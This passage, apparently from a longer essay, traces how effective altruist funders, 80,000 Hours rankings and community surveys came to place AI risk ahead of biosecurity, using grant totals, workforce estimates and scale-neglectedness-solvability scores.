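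### Funding since 2022

Open Philanthropy's AI funding grew less after ChatGPT than the news about AI would suggest. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the organization's 2024 AI safety grants at $63.6 million, below the 2022 total, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same grants. The linear trend fitted in 2022 would have predicted about $93 million for 2024.

Other funders had become more important. The same overview estimates total AI safety funding in 2024 at $111.2 million, including $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $10 million from a US government research programme and $9.9 million from a scheme for research on aligning superhuman AI. *AI safety funder bulletin* still describes Coefficient Giving as by far the field's biggest funder.

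*Historical EA funding data* (2025) gives the most useful comparison across fields. Its quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants found that AI received more money than in the previous five years or so, while other longtermist areas received about the same. The extra AI money was either new or taken from causes outside longtermism, such as global health. On that evidence, AI did not overtake biosecurity by drawing money away from it.

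One reader doubted this breakdown because several well-known groups that work on catastrophes other than AI had shrunk or closed. The breakdown used Open Philanthropy's own labels and left out other funders. The groups the reader named also mostly study many kinds of catastrophe, and they could lose money while biosecurity specialists kept theirs. A bigger weakness is that the database may have lacked as much as half of the 2025 grants for catastrophic risks, so it is too early to say what that year's order or ratio was. Coefficient Giving made more than $1 billion of grants in 2025 across all causes, and a few late entries could change the figures a lot.

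A rough estimate is consistent with flat biosecurity spending. A researcher on contract to Open Philanthropy reviewed more than 100 foundations and concluded that philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on biosecurity, roughly 4% of it from effective altruist funders. This implies about $40 million a year from those funders in the early 2020s, almost the same as Todd's figure for 2019. By comparison, the three longtermist funders in the 2024 overview (Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund) gave AI safety about $81 million.

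The researcher spent no more than 40 hours on the project and thought the results were accurate only to within a factor of two or three. If effective altruists actually spent twice the estimate on biosecurity, the gap would close. They would still provide a small share of the field's funding, since governments may spend as much as $100 billion a year on biosecurity by the researcher's loose definition, which includes influenza, vaccines and drug-resistant infections.

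The researcher's impression was that hardly any philanthropists outside effective altruism fund better protective equipment, germ-killing ultraviolet light or research on the very worst biological catastrophes. Public spending on flu vaccines is therefore a poor substitute for the work that longtermists most want done. This weakens the argument that longtermists give biosecurity less because governments already pay for so much of it.

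By 2024, Open Philanthropy had given more than $370 million for AI risk and more than $200 million for biosecurity, according to the encyclopedia article *Open Philanthropy*. Adding riceissa's figures for 2015 and 2016 to Todd's three-year totals gives at most about $128 million for AI and $129 million for biosecurity by the end of 2019. If the two totals were equal then, the entire gap of about $170 million opened after 2019.

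These figures don't fit together perfectly. If biosecurity had received $129 million by 2019 and then $40 million a year, its total by 2024 would have been about $330 million. Either Todd's estimate for biosecurity was too high, the figure of "more than $200 million" leaves out a good deal, or Open Philanthropy gave less to biosecurity after 2019 while other donors gave more. Which explanation is right matters mainly for the history before 2020, because a lower figure for biosecurity would mean that AI already had more funding by then. AI has more funding today under all three explanations.

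### How many people work in each field

In 2026 a member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team counted about 160 people worldwide whose full-time job was to reduce existential biological risk. The count leaves out people whose jobs are only partly about biosecurity, and people whose work helps reduce the risk but isn't aimed at it. It includes everyone at organisations devoted to the worst biological risks, even staff who care more about ordinary outbreaks.

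The same person put the number of organisations working on AI safety at more than 200, also in 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made that count and a colleague checked it. Many of these organisations may be tiny, but AI safety would have a smaller workforce than biosecurity only if they averaged fewer than one full-time AI safety worker each. If they averaged just under four, AI safety would have about 4.5 times as many people as biosecurity, the same ratio Todd found in 2019. A higher average would mean that the ratio has grown.

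The 160 people counted for 2026 are not directly comparable with Todd's 96, so the figures do not show that the field grew by two-thirds. Todd counted engaged effective altruists who said they worked on biosecurity of any kind, whereas the 2026 count includes people outside the movement but only those working full-time on the most extreme risks. Many of the 96 might not have qualified for the 2026 count.

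Here are the ratios and differences that these estimates give:

| | Before 2020 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist funding per year, AI and biosecurity | $40 million and $41 million (2017–2019 average) | About $81 million (2024) and $40 million (early 2020s) |
| Ratio | About 1 to 1 | About 2 to 1 |
| Difference | $1 million in biosecurity's favour | About $41 million in AI's favour |
| People, AI and biosecurity | 430 and 96 (2019) | More than 200 organisations and about 160 people (2026) |
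| Ratio | 4.5 to 1 | Above 4.5 to 1 if AI organisations average four or more full-time workers |
| Difference | 334 people in AI's favour | At least 640 people in AI's favour on the same assumption |

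## 80,000 Hours' problem rankings

AI's lead in staff may partly reflect 80,000 Hours' career advice. The organization has never published a ranking with biosecurity above AI. When it first scored the two separately, in 2016, its scores implied that an extra worker would do about 300 times as much good in AI as in biosecurity. Today it describes the gap as modest. On this measure, AI's lead was largest before 2020.

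### One cause for every catastrophe

In an early list, *Which cause is most effective?*, 80,000 Hours staff scored eleven causes on importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. The page is undated but is probably from about 2014. It mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which took that name in 2013, and 80,000 Hours had replaced the list by 2016.

80,000 Hours grouped AI and pandemics under "global catastrophic risks", along with nuclear weapons and asteroids. It gave that cause 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness, where 3 meant average for the list. The cause ranked third, behind research into which causes matter most and promoting effective altruism. Staff asked readers not to take the order too seriously.

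The list doesn't show whether AI or engineered pandemics ranked higher. Staff took seriously the "unusual" view that some of the greatest dangers would come from new technologies, such as synthetic biology, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence. To explain the low tractability score, they noted that research into the risks of synthetic biology might accidentally help someone find a dangerous use for it. But they didn't score synthetic biology separately, so the list isn't evidence that biosecurity was the top cause in those years.

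### Scores for ten problems

80,000 Hours published its first full biosecurity profile in April 2016. The announcement, *Why and how to use your career to work on biosecurity* (2016), warned that natural or engineered pathogens could kill millions or even billions of people, and that progress in synthetic biology would probably make engineered ones more dangerous.

The 2016 ranking covered ten problems. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, 80,000 Hours "recommended" three of them, namely AI, promoting effective altruism and research into priorities. The other seven were only "sometimes recommended". Effective Altruism Concepts doesn't name all seven, but the career guide that 80,000 Hours published as a book has an appendix with scores for exactly ten problems:

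| | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 14 | 11 | 2 | 27 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 13 | 10 | 3.5 | 26.5 |
| Global priorities research | 11 | 11 | 3 | 25 |
| Factory farming | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 |
| Biosecurity | 12 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| Nuclear security | 14 | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| Smoking in the developing world | 11 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Extreme climate change | 13 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
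| Health in poor countries | 13 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Land use reform | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |

The three recommended problems had the three highest totals, so biosecurity was almost certainly in the lower group. It tied for fifth with nuclear security, one point behind factory farming.

The book's acknowledgements name the staff of the time but not Brenton Mayer, who joined in February 2017, so the scores probably date from before then. They show what the organisation thought more than two years before COVID-19 and more than five years before ChatGPT.

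### How the scores work

80,000 Hours adapted its three factors from Open Philanthropy, whose version Berger had used in 2014. It wanted to estimate how much good one more worker would do, and split that quantity into three parts:

good done per extra worker = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra worker)

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores problems on scale, solvability and neglectedness. It uses logarithmic scales because problems differ so much on each factor that ordinary scores would be unwieldy. Two extra points mean ten times as much, and one extra point means about 3.2 times. A problem's three scores can be added up because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities.

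Here is the comparison between AI and biosecurity:

| | AI | Biosecurity | Difference | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 14 | 12 | +2 | 10 times |
| Neglectedness | 11 | 6 | +5 | 316 times |
| Solvability | 2 | 4 | −2 | One tenth |
| Total | 27 | 22 | +5 | 316 times |

AI's tenfold advantage on scale cancels its tenfold disadvantage on solvability, so the whole gap comes from neglectedness. Taken literally, the scores mean that one more person working on AI would do as much good as 316 more working on biosecurity.

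80,000 Hours based its neglectedness scores on spending. It estimated funding for AI risk at $1 million to $10 million a year, and noted that the US government alone spent over $1 billion on biosecurity. If a worker costs $100,000 a year, $3 million pays for 30 workers and $1 billion pays for 10,000. One more person would then add about 3% to the AI field and 0.01% to biosecurity.

Neglect matters because the first people in a field take the best opportunities, leaving less valuable ones for later arrivals. Like the earlier comparison based on Cotra's figures, 80,000 Hours' approach assumes that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. 80,000 Hours admits that this may not hold in very small fields, where early work can make later work more productive. It also warns that neglect is a good sign only if others have ignored the problem for bad reasons, the same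 doubt Karnofsky had about AI in 2014.

Todd's later account, that AI was the most likely source of the next great transformation, is an argument about scale. It may well have persuaded the staff, but in their published scores AI had an advantage of only ten over biosecurity on scale, and its low solvability score cancelled that advantage.

### How far to trust the factor of 300

80,000 Hours calls its figures extremely rough. The solvability scores are the least certain because they depend on guesses about future research. In the book, biosecurity got 4 out of 5 because there were "some plausible ways to make progress, with some expert support". AI got 2 because solutions seemed decades away and some people doubted that anyone could work on the problem yet.

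In February 2017, the organisation tried to make this factor more precise. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* redefined solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve, with 4 points for 1% and 2 points for 0.1%. The definition is clear, but nobody could measure this percentage for AI or engineered pandemics. One more point for AI would have raised its lead from a factor of 316 to 1,000.

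The definition of a problem can affect its ranking as much as the scoring does. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of that field. 80,000 Hours also tells readers to use the same definition of a problem when scoring its scale and its neglectedness.

The book appears to break that rule for biosecurity. The note on scale says that engineered pathogens could cause a global catastrophe, but the note on neglectedness counts US government spending on biosecurity in general. The suggested employers include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Gates Foundation, most of whose work has little to do with engineered pandemics. Biosecurity therefore looks less neglected than it would if staff had counted only spending on engineered pathogens,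 the risk for which it received 12 points for scale.

The AI estimate of $1 million to $10 million was narrower. It covered research aimed at the risk but not the far larger sums that companies spent on making their systems reliable. The February 2017 revision addressed this inconsistency by counting only resources that people intentionally devote to a problem. If applied strictly, the new rule would make engineered pandemics look more neglected. It could also lower their solvability score, since general public health work may already have taken some of the easier opportunities.

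The scale scores aren't quite comparable either. 80,000 Hours put the risk of extinction from AI within 200 years at roughly 10%, and thought a research programme could reduce it by at least one percentage point. In its published scheme, a one-point reduction corresponds to a score of 14, so AI's scale score already allowed for the difficulty of the problem, which then lowered its solvability score too. Biosecurity's score of 12 corresponds to a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, but the book doesn't explain how staff arrived at that score.

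To see how much these choices matter, one can change the book's scores one step at a time:

| Changes, each added to the ones above | AI | Biosecurity | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 22 | 316 times |
| AI spending rises to about $40 million a year | 25 | 22 | 32 times |
| Scale covers the whole existential risk, at Ord's figures | 27 | 25 | 10 times |
| Only a tenth of biosecurity spending counts | 27 | 27 | None |

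Todd estimates that yearly longtermist funding for AI was $40 million from 2017 to 2019. Using this figure lowers AI's neglectedness score from 11 to 9. Ord's existential risk estimates, one in ten for AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics, would give them scale scores of about 16 and 15, a gap of one point instead of two.

The last change is the most debatable. It follows the book's treatment of climate change, where staff counted only a tenth of the spending because much of it had little to do with the extreme risks. But biosecurity's score of 6 already corresponds to spending of about $1 billion, the lowest figure consistent with "over $1 billion". Without this change, AI stays ahead by a factor of ten.

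These figures suggest that 80,000 Hours' own method would have given AI a far smaller lead by 2019, and perhaps none. A one-point change in the solvability score could then have put biosecurity slightly ahead. Most of the figures came after the book, so they don't show that 80,000 Hours was wrong in 2016. Its ranking at the time was as clear as any in this history, but the size of AI's lead depended heavily on how little money AI safety had received until then.

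Even the original factor of 316 doesn't mean everyone should have chosen AI. 80,000 Hours thinks the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the typical one. A gifted biologist with no talent for computer science could therefore make up a gap of 32, though not one of 316.

In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff objected that 80,000 Hours ranked a hypothetical disaster above the solvable problems of global health, and linked this to the complaint that effective altruists rely too much on numbers. The objection has less force against ranking AI above engineered pandemics, which were also hypothetical.

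### Where staff sent people

80,000 Hours also records career changes people made because of its advice, which shows how its staff used their ranking. It rates each change by its likely impact. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reported 50 new changes rated 10, then the top category, up from 19 the year before.

80,000 Hours focused most on technical AI safety work, because staff considered it the most urgent area they could contribute to. More than 15 people were aiming to do this research at graduate school because of 80,000 Hours. Five others had turned towards AI policy or strategy, and some had gone into management and operations at AI research organisations.

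The review's summary of where people went lists biological risk last, after AI, effective altruist charities and jobs taken in order to donate the earnings. It gives no number for biological risk. The people who entered the field typically had a related degree, such as medicine, and hadn't planned to work in it until staff introduced them to people who already did.

These placements depended on who applied as well as on what staff thought most important. The AI profile, which included an offer of help, brought in about 3,000 readers and one or two very good candidates a month. 80,000 Hours also hired Niel Bowerman to work full-time on AI policy, and the review mentions no equivalent post for biosecurity. Staff were clearly putting more effort into AI, but 50 people across all causes can explain only a little of the gap of more than 300 that Todd found between the two workforces in 2019.

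Biosecurity was still becoming a higher priority for 80,000 Hours. In 2017 staff drew up their first explicit list of "priority paths", the careers they most wanted people to enter, and counted biorisk research and policy among the roles they had neglected. They also published podcast interviews about careers in the field and planned to expand into it in 2018.

In its annual review for December 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) listed reducing biological risk second among its priority problems, after AI. It came ahead of promoting effective altruism and global priorities research, which had both scored at least three points higher in the book. The order of a list in a sentence isn't a formal ranking, and the review names AI policy, AI safety research and global priorities research, but not work on biological risk, as examples of priority paths. Still, 80,000 Hours had moved biological risk into its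 top group by the end of 2018, before COVID-19, and still listed AI first.

### The 2020 profile

In the spring of 2020, 80,000 Hours replaced its 2016 biosecurity profile with *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, by Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours labelled the problem "recommended" and called it "among the most pressing problems to work on". In 2016 it had recommended biosecurity only sometimes.

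Lewis defined the subject more narrowly than the book had. He guessed that a biological disaster would begin to threaten civilisation only if it killed about 10% of humanity. That threshold excluded antibiotic resistance, which might kill 100 million people over 35 years in a bad case. He also thought COVID-19, which had just become a pandemic, very unlikely to threaten extinction.

He then asked how much of the world's biosecurity spending helped to prevent disasters of that size. Total spending was in the billions, and he guessed that it was worth about $1 billion a year after allowing for quality. AI safety received tens of millions. If AI safety received $40 million, biosecurity had about 25 times as much after this adjustment, compared with roughly 300 times in the book.

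Lewis thought most problems were less neglected than AI safety but could still be neglected in absolute terms. As evidence, he cited a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion on joint programmes for human and animal health would make pandemics 20% less likely. The estimated yearly return was 14% to 49%. Lewis considered this optimistic but still saw it as a sign that good opportunities remained.

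The profile gives its ratings in words instead of the numbers used in the book. It describes the potential impact as very large, the problem as "somewhat neglected" and progress as "moderately tractable". A reader who complained about the ranking, in *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, summarised the ratings for AI in the same terms, so the ratings no longer showed why AI ranked higher.

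80,000 Hours now openly based its ranking on judgement. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes the organisation as saying that staff regularly survey experts on particular problems and general advisers "who share our values", and that one person gathers the opinions and decides the official position.

The ranking is a useful record of what leading longtermists believed, but a poor independent check on those beliefs. 80,000 Hours names Ord and Beckstead as its trustees in the book. Ord produced the best-known estimates of the two risks, and Beckstead helped lead Open Philanthropy's work on AI. Open Philanthropy also provided half of the money 80,000 Hours raised in its 2017 funding drive, but that was its first grant to the organisation, so it can't explain why AI ranked first in 2016.

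### "Somewhat less pressing"

Alongside the Lewis report there is a shorter profile for general readers, which 80,000 Hours (2020) first published in April 2020 and revised in December 2023. The current version, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, calls pandemics "somewhat less pressing" than advanced AI, but "probably not massively less pressing". That wording is inconsistent with a difference of a factor of 316.

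80,000 Hours still compares the two risks on the three factors. It thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, but concedes that AI risk is more speculative, because pandemics have already killed on a large scale. It considers biological risk easier to reduce because medicine is an established science and experts agree on several measures that would very probably help, whereas AI safety researchers work from competing theories. It still considers AI risk more neglected, but notes that interest in AI safety began to grow rapidly in 2023.

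Estimates of biosecurity spending remain uncertain. The current profile puts US biodefence spending at $17 billion in 2019, while Lewis wrote that the government planned to spend around $3 billion on biosecurity that year. The difference amounts to about one and a half points on the old scale. A broader definition of the field probably explains the higher figure.

80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* reports that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks from AI and that preventing engineered pandemics gets $1 billion to $2 billion a year. In the published scoring scheme, a field with 10,000 full-time workers and a field with $1 billion a year both get 4 points for neglectedness. If the number of people working on AI risks is close to 10,000, AI's five-point advantage on neglectedness, which produced the whole gap between the two problems in the book, has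 almost disappeared.

The gap is larger if one counts only work on controlling AI systems. The 80,000 Hours career guide estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, which would earn 6 points. AI would then be at least two points ahead, or ten times as neglected. 80,000 Hours has published no new scores of this kind, and comparing workers with dollars is awkward. Still, the figures explain how it can rate AI higher yet call the gap modest, and how Cotra could use neglectedness to direct people to biosecurity in 2025, when the same argument had favoured AI in 2016.

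### More AI entries since 2025

80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to concentrate on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence. That June it announced a revised list in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. The organization's existing AI profile mainly concerned systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The revised list added a separate entry near the top for people who use AI to seize power, and more entries for other problems that advanced AI could create.

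80,000 Hours thought it might be even more important for people to work on power grabs than on AI takeover, because so few people were working on power grabs. This is another case where a narrowly defined problem has an advantage. AI safety as a whole is no longer a tiny field, but some parts of it have only a handful of researchers and so look extremely neglected. Biosecurity also has neglected parts, such as better protective equipment, but the rankings don't list them separately.

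By June 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' website listed seven core problems. Power-seeking AI came first, extreme power concentration second, engineered pandemics third and great power conflict fourth. Most of the six "emerging priorities" below them also concerned AI, including its misuse to create catastrophic weapons. AI had been one of ten entries in the book and was now about half of the list. Pandemics had risen from joint fifth place to third, with only AI-related problems above them.

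80,000 Hours now describes its own history less exactly. In its June 2025 update, it said AI had been its top problem since 2016, which agrees with the lists of the time. In its 2026 list, it says advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics have both been "top issues since 2016". This is only loosely true of pandemics. They were among the ten problems it had selected, but it recommended them only sometimes that year and moved them into its top group later. The newer description makes the two causes seem closer before 2020 than they were.

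The same passage adds that AI now seems "even more urgent" because general intelligence may arrive soon. Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), a copy from January, gives 2030 as the possible date. By March the passage said "within the next decade". In both versions, 80,000 Hours describes AI as more urgent than before but does not describe pandemics as less urgent.

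80,000 Hours stopped actively investigating issues unrelated to AI in April 2025. It warns that its views on them will rest mainly on past research and may go out of date, which could make its ranking of them less reliable. Engineered pandemics are a partial exception, because 80,000 Hours gives high priority to problems that interact with AI and names bioweapons as an example.

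## Surveys of effective altruist leaders and members

Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours put AI ahead of biosecurity from 2016, but only a few people made those decisions, and many of them knew one another. In broader surveys, leaders of effective altruism wanted AI to get about three times as much of the movement's resources as biosecurity in 2019, and about four times as much in 2023. Ordinary members have named AI as their top cause more often than biosecurity since 2018, when their survey first listed biosecurity separately, but in 2022 they rated the two causes almost equally.

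### The 2017 and 2018 leader surveys

The Centre for Effective Altruism used to hold a yearly Leaders Forum for senior people from the movement's organisations. 80,000 Hours surveyed attendees at the August 2017 forum and emailed organisations that had not come. It aimed to include at least one person from every organisation with full-time staff and founders who strongly identified as effective altruists. According to 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 38 of the 44 people asked took part.

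80,000 Hours asked effective altruist leaders to compare donations to four funds, for global development, animal welfare, the effective altruism community and the long-term future. The median respondent thought the community and long-term funds equally effective, and 20 times as effective as the global development fund. The results include no separate figure for AI or biosecurity. The long-term fund could in principle support both, but when asked for priorities that the four funds did not address, one leader wrote in biosecurity.

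The question was also about the next donation, so the answers depended on who managed each fund and what other money was available. Nick Beckstead ran both of the favoured funds, so a leader could have preferred them out of trust in him, without any view on whether AI or pandemics posed the greater risk.

Leaders also chose the skills the movement most needed. Expertise in machine learning or AI got 14 votes, and biology or the life sciences got nine. Government and policy experts, who could work on either cause, got 23. These votes measure shortages more than priorities. Philosophers, for example, got only one vote because the movement already had so many.

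The next survey, mostly from the June 2018 forum, had answers from 37 of the 55 people asked. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), the long-term fund won 18 of 28 votes for the most effective fund, again without separate figures for the two causes. Respondents could pick up to six skills the movement would need over the next five years, and 19 picked AI expertise while three picked biology. The ratio of AI to biology picks had risen from about 1.6 to more than six in a year, but with so few votes, a handful of people could have caused most of the change.

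A new question compared the causes more directly. It asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add one person to the community who could get a particular job. Eighteen people answered:

| Job | Median value | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| AI technical safety research | $2.5 million | $350,000 to $8.2 million |
| AI strategy research | $1.43 million | $190,000 to $10 million |
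| Policy research at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $950,000 | $250,000 to $3.8 million |

The health security job focused on preventing global catastrophic biological risks. The median for an AI safety researcher was 2.6 times as high, and for an AI strategy researcher 1.5 times. These ratios are far smaller than the factor of 316 implied by the scores in 80,000 Hours' career guide.

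80,000 Hours warned that the answers depended on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. That should affect the dollar amounts more than the ratios, since the same money would pay for either person. A bigger problem is that the ratios may also reflect how rare qualified people are for each job. If few people could get a safety job at a leading AI laboratory, leaders might value such a person highly even if they thought the two causes equally important.

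### How leaders would have divided resources in 2019 and 2020

For the 2019 forum, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours sent a survey to 56 people, and 33 answered, mostly around the start of July. Six of the respondents worked at Open Philanthropy, more than at any other organisation. Respondents estimated what percentage of the movement's resources should go to each cause over the next five years. "Resources" meant part of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible gifts from other large donors, and the work and influence of the roughly 1,000 most engaged people.

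This question covers the whole budget, while the 2017 and 2018 questions about funds covered the next donation, so the answers can differ.

On average, leaders gave AI about 30% and all longtermist causes 54.3%. That leaves about 24% for biosecurity, other extinction risks and broader longtermist work combined, so biosecurity would have ranked below AI even if it had received all of it. The survey listed AI twice, once for scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon and once for those in which it takes longer. This may have raised AI's total, because people tend to give something to every item on a list.

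80,000 Hours' *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?* draws on unpublished results from a similar event in 2020, the Coordination Forum. Todd reports that leaders there would ideally have given 28% of the movement's resources to AI and 9% to biosecurity, and he calls the results very similar to those of 2019. He estimates that AI was then getting 13% of the movement's money and labour, and biosecurity 8%.

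These answers don't fit the usual account. One 2019 respondent was already complaining about a "disproportionate focus on AI", which they thought had led to too much funding for the field and frustrated people who could not contribute to it.

### Who the leaders were

Critics objected every year that the leaders surveyed were a skewed sample. After 80,000 Hours announced the 2017 results, Jacy Reese, who had taken the survey, sorted the respondents by employer and counted 14 at organisations that built the movement or compared causes, 12.5 at organisations concerned with the far future, 3 in global poverty and 1.5 in animal welfare. Reese argued that it was unsurprising that such a group favoured the long-term and community funds.

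Robert Wiblin replied for 80,000 Hours that the survey covered organisations run by people who identified mainly with effective altruism, and so left out many good charities. He gave more weight to researchers who specialised in comparing causes, and their answers were much like everyone else's.

80,000 Hours tested for this bias in 2018 and found that giving each organisation a single vote did not substantially change the conclusions. It also contacted effective altruists working at animal and poverty charities. The median respondent in this group rated the long-term fund three times as effective as the global development fund, but a little less effective than the animal welfare fund.

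These tests address a possible excess of longtermists, who could favour either AI or biosecurity. An excess of people from AI organisations would matter more for comparing the two. The 2018 sample included five people from organisations that worked mainly on AI, such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and nobody from an organisation devoted to biosecurity. The 2019 list of employers has two people from AI organisations and again none from a biosecurity organisation, though it leaves out three people at very small groups. If both AI employees had wanted to give AI everything, the other 31 respondents would still have averaged about 25% for AI, well above biosecurity's likely share of about 9%.

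Less visibly, the choice of guests may have favoured people who shared the Centre for Effective Altruism's view of AI. Three of the centre's staff voted on whom to invite in 2019. One of them, Max Dalton, then the centre's interim director, thought their personal networks had probably biased the list. He also admitted that an introductory handbook he had published earlier probably gave too much space to AI safety.

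Aaron Gertler, who published the 2019 data, said he "wouldn't put much stock in the cause-area data". He thought most people had answered very quickly and that the numbers depended on who was invited and who replied. These are good reasons not to use the percentages to guide spending, but they matter less for a history of opinion, because a quick answer still shows which cause someone was used to thinking of as larger.

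### Leaders compared with engaged members

Critics often contrasted the leaders' priorities with the results of the Effective Altruism Survey, which anyone in the movement can take. In 2017, 41% of its 1,450 respondents named poverty reduction as their top priority, while few leaders favoured the global development fund. Todd argued in *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* that this difference mostly reflected how deeply people were involved.

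The 2019 survey asked people to rate their engagement from 1 to 5, which made it possible to compare highly engaged members with leaders. About 450 of 2,100 respondents chose 5, meaning they were heavily involved, perhaps by leading a local group or working at an effective altruist organisation. Of this group, 48% named a longtermist top cause and 24% a near-term one, such as global poverty. Leaders had wanted to give longtermist causes 54% of resources and near-term causes 24%. When Todd included people who chose 4, the longtermist share fell to 43% and the near-term share rose to 33%.

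Todd pointed out that he was comparing different things, since the leaders had divided a budget and the members had named a favourite cause. The answers can differ even when people agree. If everyone thought AI deserved 40% of resources and no other cause deserved more than 20%, all would name AI as their top cause.

Readers also suggested that engaged members might resemble the leaders because people who disliked the turn to longtermism had left or become less involved. David Moss, who works on the survey, replied that many members had switched to longtermist causes and that views among users of the movement's online forum had been fairly stable since 2017. He could not rule out that people had left before then.

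But if people left because they rejected longtermism, their leaving would not have changed how the remaining longtermists ranked AI and biosecurity. Todd's result is relevant to that ranking mainly because it shows that the leaders' priorities were not limited to a small group. He estimated that at least 1,000 people were as engaged as those who chose 5.

### Top causes in the general survey

The general survey listed AI but not biosecurity in 2015 and 2017, and it did not run in 2016. Biosecurity may have been part of the "far future" category for causes other than AI. The two causes can be compared only from 2018, when the organisers split that category.

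In 2018, 4% of respondents named biosecurity as a top priority. AI was the top priority of 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women. Leaving aside the few people in neither group, its overall share was therefore between those figures, or 2.3 to 5.7 times biosecurity's. If equal numbers of men and women had responded, AI's share would have been 16%, four times biosecurity's.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that helps run the EA Survey, reported in *EA Survey 2019* that AI came third among top priorities, behind global poverty and climate change, down from second the year before. Biosecurity stayed at 4% in 2019. AI was therefore well ahead of biosecurity before 2020, though it was not the movement's most popular cause.

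The gap narrows if one also counts people who rated each cause a "near-top priority". In 2019, between 44% and 49% of respondents rated AI a top or near-top priority, and biosecurity's share was in the same range, so the two causes were at most five percentage points apart. About 40% of respondents must have rated biosecurity a near-top priority, ten times as many as rated it the top priority.

The following invented example, with 100 voters, shows how this can happen:

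| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AI | Biosecurity | Global poverty |
| 10 | Biosecurity | AI | Global poverty |
| 40 | Global poverty | Biosecurity | AI |
| 20 | Global poverty | AI | Biosecurity |

Voters are evenly split between AI and biosecurity, 50 to 50. AI has three times as many first choices, 30 to 10, but that count ignores how the 60 people who put global poverty first rank the other two causes.

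Ratings can hide a large lead. On a five-point scale, someone who thinks AI is ten times as important as biosecurity might call AI the top priority and biosecurity a near-top one, just one point lower. Someone who thinks AI is only slightly more important might give the same ratings. Counts of first choices, on the other hand, can exaggerate a small lead. Asking people how they would divide a budget avoids both problems, but before 2020 only the leaders answered such a question.

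In 2019, AI ranked third and biosecurity fifth by average rating, which uses the whole scale. Rethink Priorities also found that more engaged members gave higher ratings to AI and other longtermist causes, and lower ones to global poverty and climate change.

AI's lead over biosecurity was probably larger among longtermists than in the whole sample. Respondents to the 2019 survey also had to choose one broad cause, such as global poverty, animal welfare or the long-term future. Of those who had named AI as a top priority, 85% chose the long-term future, compared with 55% of those who had named biosecurity. If that choice is a fair test of longtermism, counting only longtermists would make the ratio of people who put AI first to people who put biosecurity first about 50% higher.

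### Members' views since 2020

Biosecurity's share of first choices rose from 4% in 2019 to 6% in 2020, so COVID-19 raised it only slightly, if at all. Global poverty had the highest average rating in 2020, followed by AI and research into priorities, and then by biosecurity and climate change.

Biosecurity's ratings rose much more between 2020 and 2022. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, analysed answers from about 3,000 people and suggested that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine might have made biological and nuclear risks more visible. They could not be sure, because ratings for AI and several other causes also rose.

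Another measure comes close to a direct vote between two causes. Each respondent counts as 1 if they rated AI higher than biosecurity, 0 if lower and 0.5 if equal. The average, which is the probability that AI would win a forced choice, was about 0.5, so neither cause had a clear advantage. Among highly engaged members, AI had the highest average rating of any cause.

Biosecurity came closest to AI in the general survey at the end of 2022, almost three years after AI had supposedly overtaken it. ChatGPT came out while people were still filling in that year's survey. Someone who began following the movement around then would have seen two nearly equal causes and then watched AI pull ahead, and could easily have concluded that AI had only just taken the lead.

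About 600 people divided up the movement's resources in a supplementary survey that ran from December 2023 to January 2024. They gave AI 23.2% and all other existential risks 16.0%. That second category includes biosecurity, nuclear war and other dangers, so the survey has no separate figure for biosecurity. AI would lead biosecurity by 1.45 to one even if biosecurity took the whole 16%, and by 2.9 to one if it took half.

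The newest results are in Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which uses about 1,850 responses. AI had drawn level with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause. Biosecurity's average rating had fallen since 2022, while only AI's and animal welfare's had risen. Here is how the 2024 answers compare with those from before 2020:

| | Before 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
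| AI a top priority | 9% to 23% (2018) | 35% |
| Biosecurity a top priority | 4% (2018) | 15% |
| AI a top or near-top priority | 44% to 49% (2019) | About 70% |
| Biosecurity a top or near-top priority | 44% to 49% (2019) | 62% |

AI's lead in first choices grew from somewhere between 5 and 19 percentage points in 2018 to 20 points in 2024. But the ratio of first choices probably shrank, since the 2024 ratio of 2.3 to one was at the bottom of the range for 2018.

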